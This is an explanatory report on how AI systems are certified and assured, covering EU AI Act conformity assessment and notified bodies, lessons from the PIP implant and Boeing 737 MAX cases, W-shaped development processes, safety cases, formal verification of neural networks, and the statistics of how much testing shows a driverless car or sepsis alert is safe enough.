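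On industry dominance, the European Commission cited a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. I don't find this very reassuring, because the independents may well include the consultants whose clients the group wanted named, and a headcount doesn't measure who has the time to draft. The better evidence in the reply is that Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, and that consumer and trade-union organisations take part with EU funding. But the Commission concedes that the length and cost of the process still make it difficult for such groups to participate.

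The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November and found no maladministration. The finding clears only the Commission's conduct, because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and not private standards bodies. It is up to legislators to decide whether private committees should make these choices at all. The European Parliament and the member states have one direct check. They can formally object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

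### Who may act as a notified body?

A certification company accredited for AI work can't issue an Annex VII certificate unless the state has also designated it as a notified body. Accreditation is a national accreditation body's finding that the company is competent to carry out a certain kind of assessment. Designation is the state's decision to let the company act as a notified body, after which the state notifies the Commission and the other member states. Jacobs and colleagues describe accreditation as the preferred way to prove competence, so it usually comes first. For Annex VII, Europe's accreditation bodies prefer the standard for product certifiers to the one for management system auditors, because the work includes examining the product's documentation.

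DEKRA and BSI, two large certification companies, obtained accreditations in March 2026. They still needed designation before they could certify anything under the Act.

The July amendment is meant to speed up assessment by using the notified bodies that already assess medical devices, lifts and other products in Section A. These bodies may check such products against the AI requirements if their existing notification included an assessment of certain AI Act criteria, including independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where the product law provides for it, they can submit one application and undergo one assessment for both laws.

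The new rule contains a timing gap. Recital 18 describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would expire in January 2028, but the duties for these products start only in August 2028. A body that applied on time and was still waiting that August might then be unable to assess AI in products it has certified for years. Article 43(3) sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power. Courts give the articles of an EU law priority over its recitals, so the reading with no end date should prevail, though manufacturers would be wise to settle the question before an assessment begins.

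### What happened when outsiders checked

Independent assessment has a long record outside AI, and one of its best-known failures involved breast implants. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved file. Its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, but it announced every visit, never inspected the business records and never had the implants tested. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women had received PIP implants.

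A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In February 2017 the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court added that the certification procedure exists to protect patients, but left it to national law whether a negligent notified body owes them damages.

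This ruling interpreted the old medical-device directive. The regulation that replaced it, adopted the same year as the ruling, requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act requires periodic audits, but does not say how often or whether any should be unannounced, and testing during an audit is optional. An AI provider could copy PIP's fraud at almost no cost by submitting one model for assessment and shipping another. A notified body could catch this by buying the product anonymously and comparing it with the certified version, but Annex VII does not require it to.

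Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX was closer to self-assessment. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees carry out much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two aircraft crashed after this happened, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Several of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test but did not tell the FAA. Congress tightened the delegation rules in December 2020.

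The PIP and Boeing cases can't show how often outside assessment works, because people remember them for their failures, and a notified body that refuses a bad product rarely makes the news. But they do suggest that an assessor's formal status matters less than whether it gets information the company hasn't selected. TÜV Rheinland was independent, but it looked at what PIP showed it. In Boeing's case, the representatives had the information but worked for the company. By this measure, the most valuable part of Annex VII is the notified body's power to run its own tests.

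Outside assessment can also be slow. When the EU tightened its medical-device rules, manufacturers had to get new certificates for products already on sale. By October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, and an assessment commonly took more than a year. The EU extended the deadlines in 2023, to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, partly because hospitals risked losing devices they relied on. If the Commission required notified bodies to assess every hiring and credit-scoring tool now, a similar backlog would probably form. Surprise inspections of such tools already on the market might protect more people per assessor.

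### Who can block a sale elsewhere?

Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is the closest to the EU's. It requires a conformity assessment before anyone uses a high-risk system. For systems on the prime minister's list, a recognised certification body must do the assessment, which means it can keep a system off the market by refusing to certify it. Providers of other high-risk systems may do the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it.

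South Korea leaves more of the checking to the company. Under its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, the company decides whether its system counts as "high-impact" and can ask the science ministry to confirm its decision. The Act encourages but does not require certification before release. The ministry does not approve systems in advance, but it can investigate a violation and order the company to stop or correct it.

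Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers and deployers to document and assess their own systems without outside approval, and let the state's attorney general sue afterwards. The legislature postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect. New York City goes further for hiring tools by requiring an independent bias audit.

The bills before the US Congress also address who should check AI systems, but they concern the most powerful models and would not cover a typical CV tool. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing. Developers would have to take part in the testing before releasing an advanced system, but the bill as introduced does not require the system to pass.

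The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would give the government less control over evaluators and sales than Annex VII does. "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence, and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under Annex VII, a provider that fails to convince its notified body gets no certificate and cannot sell.

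## Why can learning systems not be verified and validated like ordinary software?

A notified body that runs its own tests still has to know what a passed test proves. In ordinary safety-critical software, each test is tied to a written requirement and to the code that implements it, so a pass has a fairly definite meaning. Tests of a trained network cannot be tied down in this way, because nobody can write down everything the network should do and no line of its code corresponds to a particular behavior. Engineers have had to gather other evidence, from checks on the training data to mathematical proofs of how the network behaves on small regions of input.

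### How engineers check ordinary software

Suppose a carmaker requires a car to brake if it would hit an obstacle within two seconds and the driver is not braking. Engineers break this requirement into smaller ones for the sensor, the timing and the brakes, until a programmer can implement each one in a few lines of code. They then test each piece of code against its own requirement, the combined software against the larger requirements, and finally the whole car against what drivers need. Engineers call this the V-model because diagrams show the breakdown as the descending side of a V and the testing as the ascending side. The tests against requirements are verification, and the final test against drivers' needs is validation.

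Two practices make the V-model trustworthy. Engineers keep a record that links every requirement to its code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code without a requirement is suspect because it may do something nobody asked for. Engineers also measure coverage, the share of the code that the tests run. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires more coverage as the consequences of failure get worse. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The braking rule has two conditions, so three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

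These standards were meant to suit any technology, but *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that they were written before machine learning was mature and cover its peculiarities badly.

"Validation" also has a different meaning in machine learning than in the V-model. Developers use what machine learning calls validation data to choose between candidate networks, so doing well on those data does not count as validation in the V-model's sense. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) counts such data as development data and reserves the term "verification data" for examples that independent testers keep hidden from the developers. An assessor who reads that a model "was validated" should ask which data were used and who had seen them.

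### What fails for a trained network

The first difficulty is the specification. Hawkins and colleagues start with the requirement that the car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct position, from 50 metres away. They turn this into measurable targets. The box that the network draws around a person may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits. The position must be accurate to within five pixels, and the network must detect whether anyone is there with an accuracy of at least 0.93.

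None of these targets defines a pedestrian. A programmer would need rules for whether the word covers someone on a scooter, a child half hidden by a parked van, or a man in a life-size photograph on a bus shelter. The developer of a network instead collects labelled images and uses training to find a rule, which nobody then reads. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend such a component to do and what they manage to write down the "semantic gap".

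The data therefore serve as the missing specification, and faults in the data become faults in the specification. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of eye disease in which the same model made 30% fewer errors after researchers replaced labels chosen by majority vote of three retinal specialists with labels the specialists had settled by adjudication. Gaps are harder to see than wrong labels. For a network that reads 43 kinds of road sign, they list seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Even a developer who photographed every combination would have no picture of a sign with graffiti on it if graffiti was not on the list of conditions.

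Code coverage doesn't show whether a neural network has been tested adequately. The program that runs a typical network is short. It multiplies the inputs by the weights, adds up the results, replaces negative numbers with zero and repeats this for the next layer. One photograph of an empty road runs practically all of this code, so coverage is almost complete before the network has been tested on an image containing a pedestrian. Some researchers measure which neurons fire instead. Hawkins and colleagues accept this as a way to find unusual inputs, but not as an equivalent to code coverage. No requirement specifies what a given neuron is for, so making it fire in a test doesn't check any requirement.

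Faults are also repaired differently. In ordinary software, a programmer edits the lines responsible, and the links between code and requirements show which tests to repeat. The developer of a neural network adds images of the cases it missed and retrains it, which can change all the weights at once, including those behind behaviour that had already passed its tests.

How much this matters depends on how much harm a failure could do. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that a learned system can meet every objective of the existing airborne standards if a failure would do little harm and its developers follow certain rules. This is partly because the standards require less in such cases. DO-178C, for example, sets no coverage target at level D. Other researchers have reached level C,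 for instance with a network that recognises runway signs, but the difficulty lies in levels B and A, which are stricter.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even a large and careful test set may not show what a network has learned. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details of training such as the starting weights. On ordinary test images their accuracy was nearly identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies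 would be most accurate on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Distribution shift alone would not explain these differences, because it would make all the models worse by about the same amount.

The effect also appeared in medicine. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again identical except for random starting values, differed more from one another on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability differed clearly for the new camera. Only 287 images came from that camera, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though a statistical test suggested that it was more than noise.

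The experiments are old, and the classifiers are weak by today's standards. But D'Amour and colleagues also tested a stronger model, pre-trained on 300 million images, and its copies still performed differently on low-contrast pictures. The best counter-evidence came a year later, when John Miller and colleagues compared a wide range of image models and found that those that scored better on ordinary tests usually did better on shifted data too. The two findings are compatible because an ordinary test score helps distinguish a good model from a mediocre one but is a poor guide when the candidates are nearly tied, as they usually are at the end of development.

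Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, trained very small networks to reproduce the advice of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and repeated every training run five times. Beyond 50 to 100 neurons per layer, extra neurons hardly improved the typical result, but they made the number of errors vary much more from run to run. These networks only had to memorise known answers, so the experiment doesn't show how they would handle new situations. It does show that the same training recipe can produce different networks even when the models are small and the data doesn't consist of messy photographs. A provider therefore can't carry test results for one set of weights over to the next training run.

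### The W-shaped process

Aviation engineers responded by adding another V. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the W-shaped process comes from a joint report by the Swiss company Daedalean and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA. One V produces a trained model and checks it, and the other puts that model onto the aircraft's hardware and checks it again. For the pedestrian detector, the steps would be these:

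1. **Requirements.** Engineers write the measurable targets and describe the conditions in which the detector must meet them, such as the types of road, the speeds and the weather.
2. **Data.** They work out what the images must contain to represent those conditions, collect them, and check the collection and its labels.
3. **Training.** They choose the kind of network and the training settings, record their reasons and train the model.
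4. **Checks on the trained model.** They test it against the targets on images that played no part in training, including difficult ones, and see whether small changes to an image upset the result.
5. **Implementation.** They convert the model for the computer in the car, often by rounding its weights so that it runs faster.
6. **Checks on the deployed version.** They repeat the tests on that computer, then test the whole car.

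The last step is needed because a network can give different answers on different machines. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers had to prescribe the exact software version for checking disputed results, because computers round numbers differently and an input close to the boundary between two labels can fall on either side.

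In the last two steps, engineers can rely on familiar methods. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) explains that the aviation industry's draft standard for machine learning builds the W-shaped process on DO-178C and its counterpart for hardware. The steps on data and training are new, and they are the vaguest. According to Christensen and colleagues, EASA wants these steps to provide numerical limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data, and evidence that it behaves stably in all operating conditions, including rare ones. For the large networks that recognise images, the limits that theory can guarantee are usually too loose to be useful, so engineers use statistical testing instead. EASA describes these objectives as a first usable set, not definitive guidance, but it has since proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation.

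Daedalean tested the process with the US Federal Aviation Administration on a camera system that finds runways. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) reports that the system detected runways from up to 5 kilometres away and that the process was compatible with the FAA's rules. This is encouraging, but compatibility means only that the process yields the kind of evidence a regulator expects. A single project can't show whether the process catches faults that ordinary testing would miss. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still described uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

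### The safety case

A team can complete every step of the W and still have a dangerous detector if, for example, 0.93 was the wrong target. Somebody has to argue that the results show the detector is safe. A safety case sets out that argument in structured form, with evidence for each claim, for one stated use in one stated environment. AMLAS, developed by Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York, is a method for building the part of the safety case that covers a learned component.

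| Stage | What the developer must argue | Evidence for the pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Which of the car's safety requirements depend on the component | The 50-metre requirement, with descriptions of the car and the roads |
| 2. Requirements | The measurable targets capture the safety requirement | Expert review, or a simulated car whose detector just meets the targets |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Counts by light, weather and pose, and the rules for labelling |
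| 4. Learning | The developers chose and trained the model sensibly | A log of their decisions, and results on internal test data |
| 5. Verification | The model meets the targets on unfamiliar inputs | Independent tests on hidden data, proofs, or both |
| 6. Deployment | The component still works once it is inside the car | Tests of the whole system in realistic scenarios, and a log of errors |

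The simulation in stage 2 tests the specification before a network exists. If a simulated car hits people even though its detector meets every target, the targets are wrong, and training a network to meet them will not prevent the collisions.

In stage 5 the testers try to break the model. Hawkins and colleagues suggest a scene with rain, fog, ice on the road, high beams on, and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Development data rarely contain such a combination, but the car may encounter it. The testers must keep their examples secret, because developers who saw an image the model got wrong could train it to get that image right without fixing the underlying weakness.

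Engineers have applied AMLAS in full at least once. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, tested in a simulator. AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence. Its stages are harder to separate when a system learns by trial and error. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to a delivery vehicle that learns this way. It notes that developers design the reward function in stage 4, but that this function influences which situations the vehicle explores and so changes the data from stage 3.

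The main benefit of a safety case is that it exposes judgements that would otherwise stay hidden, such as the reasons for thinking 0.93 is enough, so an assessor can challenge them directly. The main danger is that people write it to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the aircraft's safety case should have revealed the fire risk, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Providers that assess their own systems under the AI Act will be under similar pressure. The Act doesn't require a safety case, but providers that organise their technical documentation as one should let somebody outside the project look for reasons why the main claim might be false.

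### Proving that an output cannot change

A test examines only one input at a time. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number may go up or down by one step of brightness, or stay the same, there are about 10^1,465 possible images, which would all look the same to a person. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover all of them at once. The law hardly requires this yet, since none of the seven checks that Buscemi and colleagues list for technical robustness is a mathematical proof.

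The property that researchers prove most often is local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x if every input within distance ε of x gets the same label:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

For images, "distance" often means the largest change in any single pixel value.

One case is small enough to prove by hand. Take a network with a single input x and a single hidden neuron:

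h = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = 1 − 3h

The network answers "clear" if y is positive and "obstacle" otherwise. Is it locally robust at x = 0.5 for ε = 0.1? The input can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and the proof carries this interval through the network:

- 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2.
- The maximum with zero cuts off the negative part, so h lies between 0 and 0.2.
- 3h lies between 0 and 0.6, so y lies between 0.4 and 1.

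So y stays positive and the answer is "clear" for all the infinitely many inputs in the interval. With ε = 0.2 the property is false. The input x = 0.7 is a counterexample, because it gives h = 0.4 and y = −0.2.

This method, interval bound propagation, is fast and never proves anything false, apart from rounding errors, but it often fails to prove true statements. Suppose a network has two neurons, a and b, which both compute max(0, x), and an output y = a − b + 0.15. Since a and b are always equal, y is always 0.15. Interval bound propagation doesn't track this equality. For x between 0.4 and 0.6, it uses only the fact that a and b each lie in that range, so it puts y between −0.05 and 0.35, which doesn't prove that y is positive. Splitting the range of x in half solves this. For x between 0.4 and 0.5, the same calculation puts y between 0.05 and 0.25, and the upper half gives the same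 result, so y is positive throughout. However, the number of pieces can double with every split, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### What current tools can prove

The best tools combine tighter bounds with clever splitting and run on graphics processors. In the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. That rate doesn't apply to an arbitrary network, because entrants vote on which sets of problems count in the main track.

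The properties cover more than robustness. Some tasks concern networks of about 13,000 parameters that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Others ask whether predicted settings for a power grid stay close to its physical limits, or whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. The largest network, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters, but some of its 18 tasks allow only one pixel to change. The two vision transformers, which belong to the same family as modern language models, have at most 76,000 parameters, while the largest openly available language models have around a trillion. These two transformers classify about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

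Verifiers also have bugs, like other software. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, at least once gave a wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying it. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 tasks without a recorded error, and its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. A longer-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for every tool to output a proof. A small, simple program could then check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the tool that found it.

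Provability also costs accuracy. Researchers can train a network so that proofs about it become easier, and then count the test images that it classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove local robustness. This is its certified accuracy. The competition report gives results for a standard set of small photographs on which large, conventionally trained models exceed 99%:

| Network and largest permitted change per pixel value | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished after 1,000 seconds |
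|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Standard, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |

A change of 2/255 is less than 1% of the brightness range. The wide network is slightly better on ordinary photographs but has lower certified accuracy, partly because the verifier ran out of time on it more often. Even if all the unfinished cases were robust, its certified accuracy would be below 75%.

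Randomised smoothing works for much larger networks, because it only has to run them and doesn't analyse what is inside. The method adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and takes the most common label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that this majority label stays the same for every input within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

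Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ is 0.25, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01, then R is 0.125 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 0.58. R is the straight-line distance across all pixel values, each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. In the small colour image above, an R of 0.58 would allow each of the 3,072 values to change by about 1% of the range, or a single value to change by more than half the range.

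The guarantee applies only to the majority vote, not to the original network. The developer must estimate p_A from a sample, so the radius has a small chance of being wrong. A useful estimate can take tens of thousands of runs for a single image, which is far too slow for a car that has to brake. Adding noise increases σ but makes the images harder to recognise, which lowers p_A.

### Is the proved property the one that matters?

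A proof of local robustness shows that the label will not change near one particular image, whether or not that label is correct. It also covers only the kind of change that someone has put into a formula, and the changes that matter for the safety of a car's passengers can rarely be expressed that way. Hawkins and colleagues observe that a proof for pixel changes below 0.06 gives the user little information about how the network will perform in rain. Rain changes many pixels by a lot, in patterns that no simple limit per pixel describes.

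Researchers have tried to prove more meaningful properties. One set of problems in the competition lets a robot's camera move and turn instead of letting pixels change freely, but the camera moves only around a hundredth of a millimetre. Another set puts a second network, which generates realistically distorted images, in front of the classifier and requires a proof covering every image that network can generate. Somebody must then show that the generated distortions resemble real ones. The semantic gap therefore reappears in the choice of what to prove, and closing it is a task for validation, where mathematics is of little help.

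Proofs are most useful where a complete specification exists, as it does for a few safety-critical components, such as the collision-avoidance system that Christensen and colleagues studied. Its designers calculated the best advice for every point on a grid of aircraft positions and speeds, so the right answer is known at each point. Christensen and colleagues trained networks to reproduce these answers, checked them at every grid point, and built a separate table of correct answers for the points that the networks got wrong. The combined system looks in the table first and uses the network only if the table has no entry. In the version for turning left or right, the networks were correct at 99.65% of the points and the table supplied the rest, so the system is correct at every grid point.

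There is no such guarantee between the points, because the system rounds each real situation to a nearby grid point. An earlier version of the technique proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one moment in the encounter. The memory saving, which is the reason for using a network, is also unproven. The system for turns needs 4.76 MiB, and Christensen and colleagues compare this with at least 4 GiB for the full collision-avoidance system. But their simplified version has only about 2.15 million grid points, and a plain list with one byte of advice for each would need about 2 MiB. The technique may still save memory for the full-scale tables, which are up to 10,000 times larger.

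A small verified network can also filter the inputs to a large unverified one. VNN-COMP includes networks with about 4,000 parameters that recognise certain kinds of sentence, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and their designers suggest placing them in front of a larger language system. A much bigger, unverified network first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only what happens after that. It applies to a region around each example sentence, chosen to contain some paraphrases, but a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the region.

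A safeguard that doesn't use machine learning avoids this weakness. If a factory robot has a laser scanner that cuts the power whenever anything comes within a metre, engineers can verify the scanner's few rules with the V-model, including coverage. Hawkins and colleagues accept that such a backup can reduce the evidence needed for the learned component. The robot's camera system would still have to recognise people well enough to avoid constant stops, but a person it missed could be injured only if the scanner failed too. A recruiter's CV tool can't have a backup like this, because no simple rule can detect that it has overlooked a suitable applicant.

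## How much testing would show that a learning system is safe enough?

If a provider has neither a proof nor a simple backup such as the laser scanner, it has to test the system and count its failures. The number of tests it needs depends mainly on how rare the failures must be. A few hundred tests can show that a system fails less than once in a hundred attempts, but it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that a driverless car kills no more people than human drivers do. The failure rates required in aviation are so low that it is impractical to demonstrate them by testing alone.

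### The basic limit

Suppose a system passes n tests in a row. If it fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent of one another, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the provider can claim a failure rate below 1%, and after 3,000 a rate below 0.1%. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the provider needs over 50% more tests to support the same claim.

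The 95% means that a system with a failure rate above the bound had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that this system is safe also depends on how safe it seemed before the test.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013 US roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate shows that the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

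The 275 million miles are a minimum, and even a safe car could easily fail to complete them without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance. A car twice as safe would have only a 22% chance of causing none, and one ten times as safe a 74% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far the cars must drive if some deaths occur. If a car really is 20% safer than human drivers, testers need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. If the car is only 5% safer, they need 215 billion.

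The assumption of a 100-car fleet is out of date. The robotaxi company Waymo passed 2,000 cars in 2025. A fleet of that size could cover 275 million miles in under eight months, though 11 billion would still take about 26 years. But a fleet that large is already carrying the public, so the evidence comes too late to inform the decision to put the cars into service. Waiting also has a drawback. According to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), cars released early might improve faster and save more lives overall, although a bad crash could turn the public against them.

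### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft software faces a much stricter target. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

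Even if engineers fix the bugs they find and extrapolate from the improvement, testing can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Testing is practical only for a system that receives inputs rarely and that engineers can test quickly. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, but for a system that gets one input a month, 16 days of testing are enough if each test takes a tenth of a second.

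Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year in a different way. For an assessor who starts with no view about the failure rate, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has about an even chance of failing in the next 1,000. A period without failures supports a prediction over a period of roughly the same length, which is of little use to someone who needs a billion hours without failure.

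### Can other evidence replace miles?

In a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini still considers RAND's conclusion right, but he stresses that it applies only when neither the car nor its use changes and accident-free driving is the only evidence. An assessor usually knows more, for instance that engineers have verified a separate emergency-stop system.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine such knowledge with road tests. The assessor states a confidence θ that the car already meets an ambitious target ε, say a hundred times safer than human drivers. Many detailed beliefs fit that statement, and the method picks the one least favourable to the car. If no deaths occur, this means a probability θ that the death rate is exactly ε, and a probability 1 − θ that it is just above p, the limit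 the car must meet. Bayes' theorem then gives the miles needed for 95% confidence that the car meets the limit:

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

If p is the human death rate and θ is 0.9, n is 69 million miles, which is a quarter of RAND's figure. For the same p, n rises to 476 million miles if θ is 0.1.

Most of the reduction in test miles comes from the assessor's initial confidence. An assessor who starts out 90% sure is already close to the required 95%, and one who starts at 95% needs no road test under the formula. The dispute is then over whether anyone can justify being 90% sure, before the road tests, that a car is a hundred times safer than human drivers. The method at least makes that assumption explicit. Deaths also sharply increase the number of miles it requires. If the cars had killed 43 people, an assessor with the same initial 90% confidence would need 79 billion miles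 to conclude that they were 20% safer than human drivers, compared with about 5 billion under RAND's method.

Simulated miles are far cheaper than real ones, but a bound computed from them applies to the simulated world, which contains only the hazards that its designers thought of or copied from recordings. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven over 20 million miles on roads and over 10 billion in simulation. That total would exceed RAND's minimum many times over if both kinds of miles counted equally. Zhao and colleagues use failure-free simulation more cautiously, as a reason to raise θ.

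Testers can also count less severe events. By the same calculation, 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would show that a driverless car is no worse than human drivers on those measures. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death, but a driverless car could have a different ratio. It might avoid nearly every parking bump but very occasionally fail to see a pedestrian while travelling at full speed. The human benchmark is also uncertain, because people don't report every crash. Kalra and Paddock estimate 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the reported 190. Another popular proxy is a fall in how often safety drivers take over from the car. Zhao and colleagues find it useful for planning tests but reject it as a basis for safety claims.

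These replies reduce the number of miles needed but don't remove the problem. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain when driverless cars went on sale, and recommended pilot projects and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

### How many patients does a sepsis alert need?

Many high-risk systems fail often enough for a sample of ordinary size to measure. Suppose the maker of a sepsis alert expects it to catch 90% of sepsis cases. Doctors call this recall figure the sensitivity. To know it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the maker needs this many cases:

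n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 139

Only patients who have sepsis count towards the 139. If 2% of patients develop it, the maker must follow about 7,000 patients to find enough cases. To measure sensitivity equally well in a particular group, such as patients over 80, it needs 139 cases from that group. If the group makes up a tenth of all patients and also develops sepsis at a rate of 2%, the maker must follow about 70,000 patients or recruit more from the group.

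The result still has a range, here roughly 85% to 95%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that whoever sets the minimum must also decide how much of that range has to lie above it. If a hospital requires 88%, an estimate of 90% passes, but the lower end of the range does not. A cautious assessor would use the lower end, which also rewards makers for testing on more patients.

### When do test results carry over to use?

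All these calculations apply only to the test conditions. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing is needed when the conditions change. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, enough for the claim above. If the assessor is 99% sure that a second city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs another 19 million miles there. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs 170 million. This is far more than in the first city because the assessor no longer has the strong initial confidence in the car's safety that made 69 million enough.

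The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen without a local test. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an outside validation that compared the model's scores during more than 38,000 hospital stays with whether the patients developed sepsis. According to a summary by Patient Safety Solutions, the model raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

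*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic's own figures had been between 0.76 and 0.83.

Epic disputed the study (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). One of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and attributed the gap to different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Results also varied across outside validations, from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

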